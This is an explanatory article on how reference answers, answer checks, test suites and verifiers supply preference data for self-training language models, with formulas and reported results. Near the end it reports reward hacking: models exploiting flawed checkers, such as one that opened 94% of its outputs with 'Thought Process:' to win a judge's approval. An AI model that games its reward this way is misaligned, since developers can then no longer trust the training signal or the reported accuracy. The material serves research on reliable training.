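# Reference answers and verified signals as sources of supervision in preference data for self-improving language models

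## What are preference pairs, reference answers and verified signals?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then train it further to make its responses more useful or more often correct. Much of this later training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training shifts the model towards responses like the preferred one.

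Originally, people decided which response was better. This is slow and expensive, and hard problems require expertise, so researchers turned to self-training, in which a model generates the responses, some procedure selects or ranks them, and the model trains on the result. Mathematics and programming suit this well because many problems come with something to check against, such as a known final number, a worked solution or a set of tests. A developer may use this reference as the preferred response, show it to the model while the model writes, use it only to mark finished attempts, or give it to a judge. The resulting pairs can look much alike, but some train the model to copy a solution that someone else wrote, while others train it to repeat its own successes.

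### One round of self-training

A round starts with a model and a list of problems with known answers. The model writes several responses to each problem, sampling tokens with enough randomness that the responses differ. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known one. It then pairs correct responses with incorrect responses to the same problem, marking the correct one in each pair as preferred and the incorrect one as rejected. A problem yields no pairs if the model got it right every time or wrong every time. The developer then trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of this loop.

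Even a self-training method can train on a good deal of reference text alongside the model's own. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Li and Lu (2024) sampled five responses per question and trained the model on pairs of right and wrong ones. The resulting model then wrote three more responses per question, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the correct ones. They also began with a warm-up on human-written solutions, which stayed in the training set in every round.

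A response is on-policy if it comes from the current version of the model being trained. In the loop above, the pairs are on-policy only at the start of each round, because the model changes during the round while the pairs stay fixed.

### Three training rules

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given target texts. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

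$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is low when the model gives each successive token of the target a high probability. The target may be a person's solution or a response of the model's own that survived a filter, and the formula is the same for both. It has no place for a rejected response.

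Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both halves of a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built its loss from a ratio of two probabilities for the same response $y$:

$$\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss compares this ratio for the two halves of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

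Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the whole response $y$, and a frozen copy of the starting model assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1, as did Pang and colleagues in their work on school mathematics.

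At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on each update. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Some methods add a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred response, which pushes its probability up.

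The formula has a derivation behind it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, in which each response has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then consider a model that earns as much score as it can while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the frozen copy. For the best such model $\pi_r$, the score satisfies

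$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum that is impractical to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. No step of this requires the preference to come from a person, which is why the same loss works when a program matching answers picks the winner.

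Papers call the frozen copy the "reference model", hence the subscript in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which makes it easy to confuse with a reference answer. A reference answer is a fact about a problem, such as a number. The reference model is a neural network that assigns some probability to any text, including wrong answers, and the DPO loss uses it only as the baseline for measuring change. Deleting every reference answer from a dataset would not change $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In repeated self-training, the reference model is usually the model from the end of the previous round, so it stays frozen for only one round.

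In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on fresh responses it writes throughout training instead of on fixed pairs. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$ using the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and two of eight responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in incorrect responses less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the model. Every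 token in a response gets the same advantage, and a group that is all correct or all incorrect produces no learning signal from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained scoring model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on the result of an automatic check.

### What there is to check against

A reference answer is the known final result of a problem, without any reasoning. Using one requires little more than a convention for where the model writes its own result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, had the model write its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. Because the rule checks only the final answer, a response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still matches.

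A reference solution is a full worked argument or program known to be right, written by a person or another model. It contains much more information than an answer alone, but is poorly suited to automatic marking. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains that scoring programs by their textual similarity to a reference fails to recognise the many different programs that do the same thing.

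A test suite avoids the problem by running the program. Each test pairs an input with the output or behaviour that a correct program must produce, and a program counts as correct when it passes every test. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, HumanEval, averages 7.7 tests per problem, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that, in general, checks by execution depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

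A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, takes a theorem in formal notation and a proposed proof, and checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. It doesn't need an answer or a solution in advance. Someone still has to write the formal statement, and a statement that doesn't match the intended problem can still have a valid proof.

A verified signal is the result of running a check of this kind on the model's own output, for example, whether the answer matches the reference, the tests pass, or the checker accepts the proof. The result is usually a single yes or no. Unlike a reference answer, which exists before the model writes anything, a verified signal is produced afterwards.

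### One problem, six arrangements

In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The reference solution multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, doubles that to get 12 pages a week, and multiplies by 52 weeks to get the reference answer, 624.

In a hypothetical run, a model attempts the question eight times with nothing else in its prompt. Five attempts end in 624. Two end in 312, one because it leaves out the second friend and the other because it counts James as writing once a week instead of twice. The last multiplies 12 pages by 12 months and ends in 144.

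The most direct way to use a reference solution is to make it the preferred text in a pair and one of the model's attempts the rejected text. SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), builds its pairs this way, with human-written responses as the preferred texts. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit that includes SPIN, explains that the previous round's model writes a response to every prompt, and that response is always rejected in favor of the human one. The method does not check whether the model's response is correct. Since five of the eight attempts at the letters problem are correct, the rejected response would more often than not be correct, and in that case the pair would teach a preference for the human author's way of writing the solution. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) classifies preference datasets by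 where the two responses come from and how the winner is chosen, and in its scheme this is the case where the source alone determines the winner.

The developer can also put the reference in the prompt. They tell the model that the answer is 624 and have it write out the reasoning, then remove the hint and store the resulting answer-conditioned response as if the model had produced it from the question alone. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this for problems its model had failed. To make a pair, the developer marks the answer-conditioned response as preferred over an unaided attempt, say one that ended in 312. The model wrote both responses, but it had privileged information when writing the preferred one, meaning information available during training but not when the model is used. A hint taken from the reference solution, such as "first find the pages per week", works the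 same way and reveals more of the method.

In the arrangement closest to the basic loop, the reference answer is not included in any prompt or training text. A program compares it with the eight finished attempts, and the developer pairs one that ended in 624 with one that ended in 312 or 144. The reference answer contributes only the order of the two responses to the training data. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that reached 624 through faulty reasoning, such as claiming that James writes 12 pages a month and that a year has 52 months, would also be preferred.

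A language model can replace the matching program as judge. It reads the question, two attempts and the reference solution, and picks the better attempt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for open-ended instructions, which have no final number to match, and the model being trained acted as its own judge. The prompt tells the judge to check each output's facts against the reference, consider how closely the output matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. On the letters problem, such a judge could rank two attempts that both end in 624, which a matching program cannot do. More of the reference can also influence the choice, because an attempt may now win by resembling the reference in style and scope.

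When there is no reference answer, the most common answer among the attempts can serve as a majority-vote label. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, count how many of the $k$ attempts share each final answer, prefer an attempt with the most common answer and reject one with the least common. They skip problems on which the most common answer has too few votes, and they weight each pair by the difference in votes divided by $k$. In the letters problem, 624 has five votes and 144 has one, so the pair gets a weight of (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The method assumes that correct attempts agree while wrong ones give different answers. This assumption can fail, because two unrelated slips in the letters problem both lead to 312. If five of the eight attempts had made one slip or the other, 312 would have become the preferred answer.

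The last arrangement produces no pair. In on-policy self-distillation, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe, one model plays two parts. The student has only the question $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat{y}$. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution $s$ added to its prompt. It writes nothing; it goes through the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, by minimising

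$$\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, s, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\Big)$$

averaged over problems and attempts. $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the bar over $\theta$ signifies that the update changes the student's side only. Suppose the student has written that James fills 6 pages a week and continues with "6 ×". The student may lean towards 52 as the next token. The teacher, with the doubling step in its prompt, puts more weight on 2, and the student receives that correction at that token, where GRPO would only have marked the whole attempt wrong. The correction follows one particular solution, however. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, point out that a reference is only one valid way to solve a problem, with its own order and phrasing.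 A student who first counted four letters a week and then multiplied by three pages would be equally right.

| How the reference enters | Who sees the reference | What text the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Solution as the preferred text | The model, as a text to reproduce | The reference solution (preferred) and the model's own attempt (rejected) |
| Answer or hint in the writer's prompt | The model, while it writes the preferred response | An answer-conditioned response (preferred) and an unaided attempt (rejected) |
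| Answer as the key for a checker | A matching program | Two unaided attempts, one correct and one incorrect |
| Solution in a judge's prompt | The judge, which may be the same model | Two unaided attempts in the judge's order |
| No reference, majority vote | Nobody | Two unaided attempts, one with the most common answer and one with the least common |
| Solution in a teacher's prompt | The teacher, a copy of the same model | One unaided attempt, with the teacher's probabilities as the target at each token |

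### Scoring the trained model

Because a model's responses vary from sample to sample, researchers test it several times on each problem. Average accuracy over $k$ samples, or Avg@k, is the share of all sampled responses that are correct. With $N$ problems, and $y_{jm}$ equal to 1 when response $m$ to problem $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Avg@}k = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{k} y_{jm}.$$

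Avg@k estimates how often a single response is right. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Two models can have the same Avg@k but different pass@k. For example, with eight samples on each of four problems, a model that always solves two of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves every problem on half of its attempts also has an Avg@8 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 100%.

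Pass@k from exactly $k$ samples is a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With two correct responses out of eight, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

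If self-training raises Avg@k but not pass@k at a large $k$, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. A rise in pass@k at a large $k$ suggests that the model now solves problems it could not solve before. Pass@k also overstates how well a model works in practice, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ responses passes the tests, and a person using the model on a new problem usually has no tests to pick out a correct response.

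## What does a model learn when its own attempts are checked against an answer?

When the reference answer is used only to check the model's own responses, it determines which response is preferred in each pair. That ordering is arguably still a label, since it comes from a known answer, but every method in the pairs comes from the model itself. Training can make the reasoning behind the model's successes more common and the reasoning behind its failures rarer, so the result depends on how often the model succeeds unaided and how often the check is right.

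### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

Pang and colleagues developed iterative reasoning preference optimization with Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The model scores far below current ones, but the experiments are still useful because they compare several ways of training on the same attempts.

For each of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, the model wrote 30 responses. A program sorted them into a correct set and an incorrect set. The researchers then paired one response from each set, going through both in order and returning to the start of a set when it ran out, until they had ten pairs per problem. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They ran four rounds and did not reuse pairs from earlier ones.

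The training loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the winning response and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, balances the two parts. The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winner, divided by length. On GSM8K, the winners' probability fell during training under plain DPO and rose with the added term. The gap between winners and losers widened in both cases.

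The table gives the percentage of test problems that a single response answers correctly. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 63.5 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on the winners only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO on the first-round pairs | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
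| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

Adding the likelihood term raised the GSM8K score by 11 points when the training pairs were identical. Fine-tuning on the winners first and then running plain DPO did not produce the same gain. That sequence scored 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, the latter below the untrained model's score.

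Fine-tuning on the winning responses alone improved results less on all three benchmarks than training on both winning and losing responses. On GSM8K, it also raised the probability of the losing responses almost as much as that of the winning ones, presumably because right and wrong attempts at the same problem share much of their wording. Training on human solutions worked slightly worse than training on the model's own correct responses, but the difference of 1.7 points is too small to be strong evidence.

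Training on new attempts helped more than adding pairs from earlier ones. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with new attempts raised it to 78.0%. The gains then shrank to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 points in the fourth, as the model kept training on the same problems.

The model must have learned more than to give its most common answer every time. After training, it scored 81.6% on GSM8K with a single response. A majority vote over 32 responses from the untrained model, which roughly estimates the score from always giving the most common answer, reached 70.7%.

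In the GSM8K runs, however, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the correct set for every problem so that the set was never empty. When the model solved a problem in half its attempts, the human solution was one of about 16 candidates for the preferred answer. When the model never solved a problem, the human solution was the only candidate, so it was the preferred answer in all ten pairs. On the hardest problems, the model therefore learned to prefer a reference solution. ARC provides no worked solutions, so there the researchers skipped the questions that the model never got right, and accuracy still rose by 8.9 points. The method evidently works without human text, but the GSM8K figures do not show how much of the gain on that benchmark came from the answer check alone.

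### Can this replace reinforcement learning?

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the approach with online reinforcement learning in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They started from Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran six rounds of sampling and DPO on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. The winner in each pair matched the reference answer and the loser did not. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Other groups' reinforcement learning models, trained from the same starting point, averaged 46.9% and 48.7% (two versions of SimpleRL) and 47.7% (PURE).

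The DPO run took about a day on four GPUs, or about four GPU-days. The earlier SimpleRL version took a day and a half on 32 faster GPUs, or 48 GPU-days. PURE took eight GPU-days, so the saving depends a lot on which run DPO is compared with.

The near-tie in accuracy also depends on one small benchmark. On the 500-problem MATH test, the DPO model scored 74.8%, while the three reinforcement learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.4%. It made up the difference on AMC23, where it scored 67.5%, 7.5 points above the best of the three, but AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the lead is three problems. Without AMC23, the DPO model averages 43.4% and comes last of the four, though only 0.2 points behind the earlier SimpleRL version. It is fair to say that the DPO model achieved only roughly the same accuracy as the others, at a fraction of the cost.

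The starting model made a larger difference than the training method. In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues ran one round of DPO on three general-purpose models, again using the answer key to choose the preferred responses. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 25.4% to 25.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. A shortage of correct attempts cannot fully explain Llama's small gain, because the model solved 48% of the MATH test problems when given eight tries.

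Part of the explanation may be that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH test problem, and the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another study raised the same Qwen model's score on that test by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. A gain by this model on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the answer key. Still, it did matter in Tu and colleagues' experiments which response in each pair was marked as preferred. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs before a round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy held up if the share was low but dropped sharply if it was higher.

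The model seems to become more reliable rather than able to solve a wider range of problems. After one round of training with the answer key, Qwen2.5-7B's single-response accuracy on the MATH test rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while its pass@8 went from 87.8% to 87.6%. Eight samples are too few to establish which problems a model can solve, but the results of the six-round run are consistent with this. Response length stayed about the same, and training strengthened the starting model's existing habit of using phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate".

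### Training a verifier on the same pairs

A high pass@8 is of little practical use unless something can pick out the correct response. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this. They fine-tuned one copy of a model, the generator, on correct attempts and trained another, the verifier, with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. Both training sets also included the original worked solutions as correct examples. At test time, the generator writes many responses and the verifier ranks them by the probability it assigns to each.

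To score the combination, they rank $N$ responses and compute the chance that the verifier's favourite among a random $k$ of them is correct:

$$\text{Best-of-}k = \sum_{r=1}^{N-k+1} z_r\,\binom{N-r}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

where $z_r$ is 1 if the response at rank $r$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the verifier ranks them first and fourth. Best-of-4 is then (35 + 4)/70, or 0.56. Picking at random would give 0.25, and a perfect verifier would reach the pass@4 value of 0.79.

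With Llama 2 and Code Llama models, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points on mathematics and 4 to 12 points on programming. The comparison with self-training is uneven because V-STaR chose among 64 responses, while the self-trained models gave only one. On GSM8K, V-STaR also beat majority voting over the same number of responses, which is a fairer test of the verifier.

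Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to write solutions. The accuracy of those solutions began to fall after a small number of updates, even as the verifier got better at ranking solutions. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that plain DPO can make correct responses less likely, since the verifier's loss had no likelihood term. Training on pairs of right and wrong attempts can teach a model to tell them apart without making it better at writing correct ones.

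### How many problems yield a pair?

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then $k$ independent attempts include at least one right and one wrong with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt is right and that every attempt is wrong. With eight attempts at a problem the model solves 10% of the time, the first is negligible and the second is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. This leaves a 0.57 chance of a usable pair. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is 0.08.

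| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Hard problems give almost no pairs of right and wrong attempts, although the model has most to learn from them. More sampling helps, but at a 1% success rate it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of getting a pair and about 300 to have a 95% chance. For $k$ attempts at a success rate of $p$, the expected number of right–wrong pairs is $k(k-1)p(1-p)$. With eight attempts, that is 14 pairs at a success rate of 50%, 5 at 10% and about half a pair at 1%. A developer who trains on every pair will therefore mostly be training on problems of medium difficulty.

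Easy problems also stop yielding pairs. On ARC, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model stopped making mistakes on many questions. In later rounds they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, hoping to get more wrong attempts. Tu and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2 over six rounds to make the responses more varied. Extra randomness can produce new mistakes on easy problems, but it is a poor way to find a correct solution that the model almost never writes.

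Online reinforcement learning has the same gap, since GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group is wrong. Replacing the reference answer with a majority vote, as in self-consistency preference optimization, doesn't fill the gap either, because a rare correct answer loses the vote.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When a correct answer does turn up on a hard problem, it is also more likely to be a fluke. Suppose the model reasons soundly on a share $s$ of its attempts, and an unsound attempt still gets past the check with probability $g$. Among the attempts that pass, the share with sound reasoning is

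$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

On a true-or-false question, a guess is right half the time, so $g$ is 0.5. A model that reasons soundly on 20% of its attempts will get 60% of the answers right, but only a third of those correct answers will come from sound reasoning. If the answer is instead a number that faulty attempts reach 1% of the time, 96% of the model's correct answers will come from sound reasoning. That share falls to about half on a problem so hard that only 1% of attempts are sound, even if faulty attempts still reach the right answer just 1% of the time.

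In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA 13B answer true-or-false logic questions that required combining up to five rules. They then fine-tuned the model on the attempts that ended in the right answer. Two rounds of this brought no meaningful improvement.

They then gave the model a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the question's assumptions into formal notation. Whenever it marks a step as an inference, a theorem prover lists the conclusions that follow, and the model must write one of them. Training on every right answer written with the tool raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of those answers were still guesses made after a few valid steps. Training only on attempts whose answer the prover had certified produced accuracy of up to 86%. The fairest test of the stricter filter is to compare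 this 86% with the 80%, rather than with the run without the tool, because the tool also changes how the model writes.

Lucky guesses need not ruin training when they are a small share of the correct answers. A random guess on ARC is right about one time in four, yet Pang and colleagues' model improved. It started at 77.8% accuracy, so if it guessed at random whenever its reasoning failed, about nine in ten of its correct answers would still have come from sound reasoning.

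Flawed reasoning can also lead to correct answers on arithmetic problems, although luck should be even rarer when answers are numerical. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, gives the example of a response that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 and still ends with the correct answer, 45. Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds, with eight attempts per problem in each round. One run kept every response with the right answer. Another kept only those that also passed three checks by a program, which recalculated every equation it could find, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. The main runs used supervised fine-tuning, so rejected responses were not used for training.

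| What entered the training set | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random response per problem | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Responses with the right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

Training with answer checking stopped improving at around 86%, while training with step checking was still improving in round 5. Step checking also led to a higher final score on MATH problems, which neither run had trained on, with 51.2% compared to 46.2% for answer checking.

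In the first round, the extra checks rejected 34% of the responses with right answers. That figure may include some sound reasoning, because the consistency check matches words and can flag a correct solution that uses the same noun for two different quantities. Zhang estimates from an audit of 100 rejected responses that such false rejections are rare, at about 2% to 3%. The checks also miss errors. The arithmetic check allows one wrong equation in five, and about a fifth of the responses passed by default because they contained no equation that the program could read.

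The experiment also doesn't fully establish what caused the gain. In the first round, step checking kept about 31,000 responses and answer checking kept about 47,000. No run trained on a random 31,000 of the responses with right answers, which would have helped separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The test allowed only 2,048 tokens per response, which is short for a reasoning model, so some of the early improvement in every run may come from learning to finish within the limit. The final gap of 5.2 points is well above the 1 to 2 points by which Zhang's repeated evaluations varied, but it comes from one small model trained on one set of problems.

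Zhang also tried pairs in which both responses had the right answer and only the step checks separated them. DPO on 4,426 of these pairs ended with a loss of 0.684, barely below its starting value of 0.693. Accuracy reached 91.2%, practically the same as without the pairs. Apparently, most of the benefit came from keeping flawed solutions out of the training text, and contrasting them with sound ones added little.

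### Errors in answer keys, tests and verifiers

A check can also misjudge the answer itself. It gives a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, so the formula for lucky guesses also applies to faulty checks.

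When programs that match answers by rule make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports tests of three popular programs on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on a harder dataset they recognised only 78% of the correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to differences in language, format and notation, such as an answer that includes words. A checker's settings also affect what it accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers. One configuration also accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more.

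A false negative makes a correct response the loser in a preference pair. If the winner is also correct, the pair isn't reversed, but the model still learns to avoid the loser's notation. On easy problems, these errors can make up much of the training signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the MATH test and accepted no wrong ones. If that rate holds for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, 48% of the attempts marked wrong will be correct.

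Language models that act as verifiers are more likely to accept wrong answers. One such verifier in the same survey accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses on the MATH test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Those rates would make 29% of the winners wrong on a problem that the model being trained solves half the time, and 78% on a problem it solves 10% of the time. In the second case, most pairs would contain two incorrect responses. A wrong response can beat a right one only if the verifier makes both kinds of error on the same pair.

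Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, measured how training on such pairs affects a model. Three vision-language models each wrote four responses per question about an image. A frozen verifier, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the responses without seeing the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the pair for DPO. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, one combination of model and verifier gained 9.6 points on the questions used for training and 8.0 points on unseen ones.

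The same recipe failed on MMMU, which has college-level questions from 30 subjects. Across six combinations of model and verifier, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions and fell by 1.42 points on unseen ones. Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because a developer who looked only at the training questions would see an improvement. For the combination that had worked on MathVista, only 41% of the winners in the MMMU pairs were correct, and 12% of the pairs were reversed.

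Reversed pairs do particular harm in DPO because it gives the most weight to pairs that the model seems to rank in the wrong order. At the start of training, a reversed pair pushes the model in the opposite direction to the correct pair, with equal force. Once the model has come to favour the correct response by a margin $\Delta$ in log-probability (relative to the frozen starting model), the reversed pair looks like a ranking mistake, so it pushes $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as hard as the correct pair would. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 10, that is 2.7 times as hard.

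Lin also used the reference answers to order the responses, which gave average gains of 6.67 points on the training questions and 0.80 points on unseen ones. The gain on unseen questions was about 2 points higher than with the verifier, but most of the improvement on the training questions did not carry over even with correct labels. Keeping only the pairs in which the verifier was highly confident of the winner gave a similar gain of 0.98 points on unseen questions. The test set had only 200 questions, so the averages across the six combinations are more informative than any single result.

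Incorrect programs can pass when the test suite is small. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold cut models' measured pass@k by as much as 19% to 29%. Tests can also be wrong, especially when models write them. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming tasks and test inputs, ran several candidate solutions on each input, and took the most common output as the expected one. When they checked this method on 500 real tasks with known outputs, using eight solutions per task, 5.27% of the outputs it selected were wrong.

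That rate is low for a single test, but the risk adds up over a suite. If errors were independent, 66% of suites with 20 tests would contain at least one wrong output, and a check that requires every test to pass would then reject a correct program. In practice errors seem to cluster, as people who audited 150 of the generated tasks found wrong outputs in only 12.7% of them. Nearly all of these came from one fault, tests with empty expected outputs, which Wu and colleagues then filtered out. Their reinforcement learning stage also rewards the share of tests passed, so a correct program loses only part of its reward to one bad test. Neither measure addresses the tendency of solutions from the same model to share mistakes, which weakens voting. With four solutions per task, taking two from each of two models improved the accuracy of the expected outputs by 2.64 points.

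Random checking errors do less damage than errors a model can learn to trigger. In one reinforcement learning experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on the MATH test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A model trained against a flawed judge began 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened that way. DPO gives a model fewer chances to discover such a trick because the pairs stay fixed within a round, but sampling new pairs each round gives it another.

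### What step checking repairs, and what it costs

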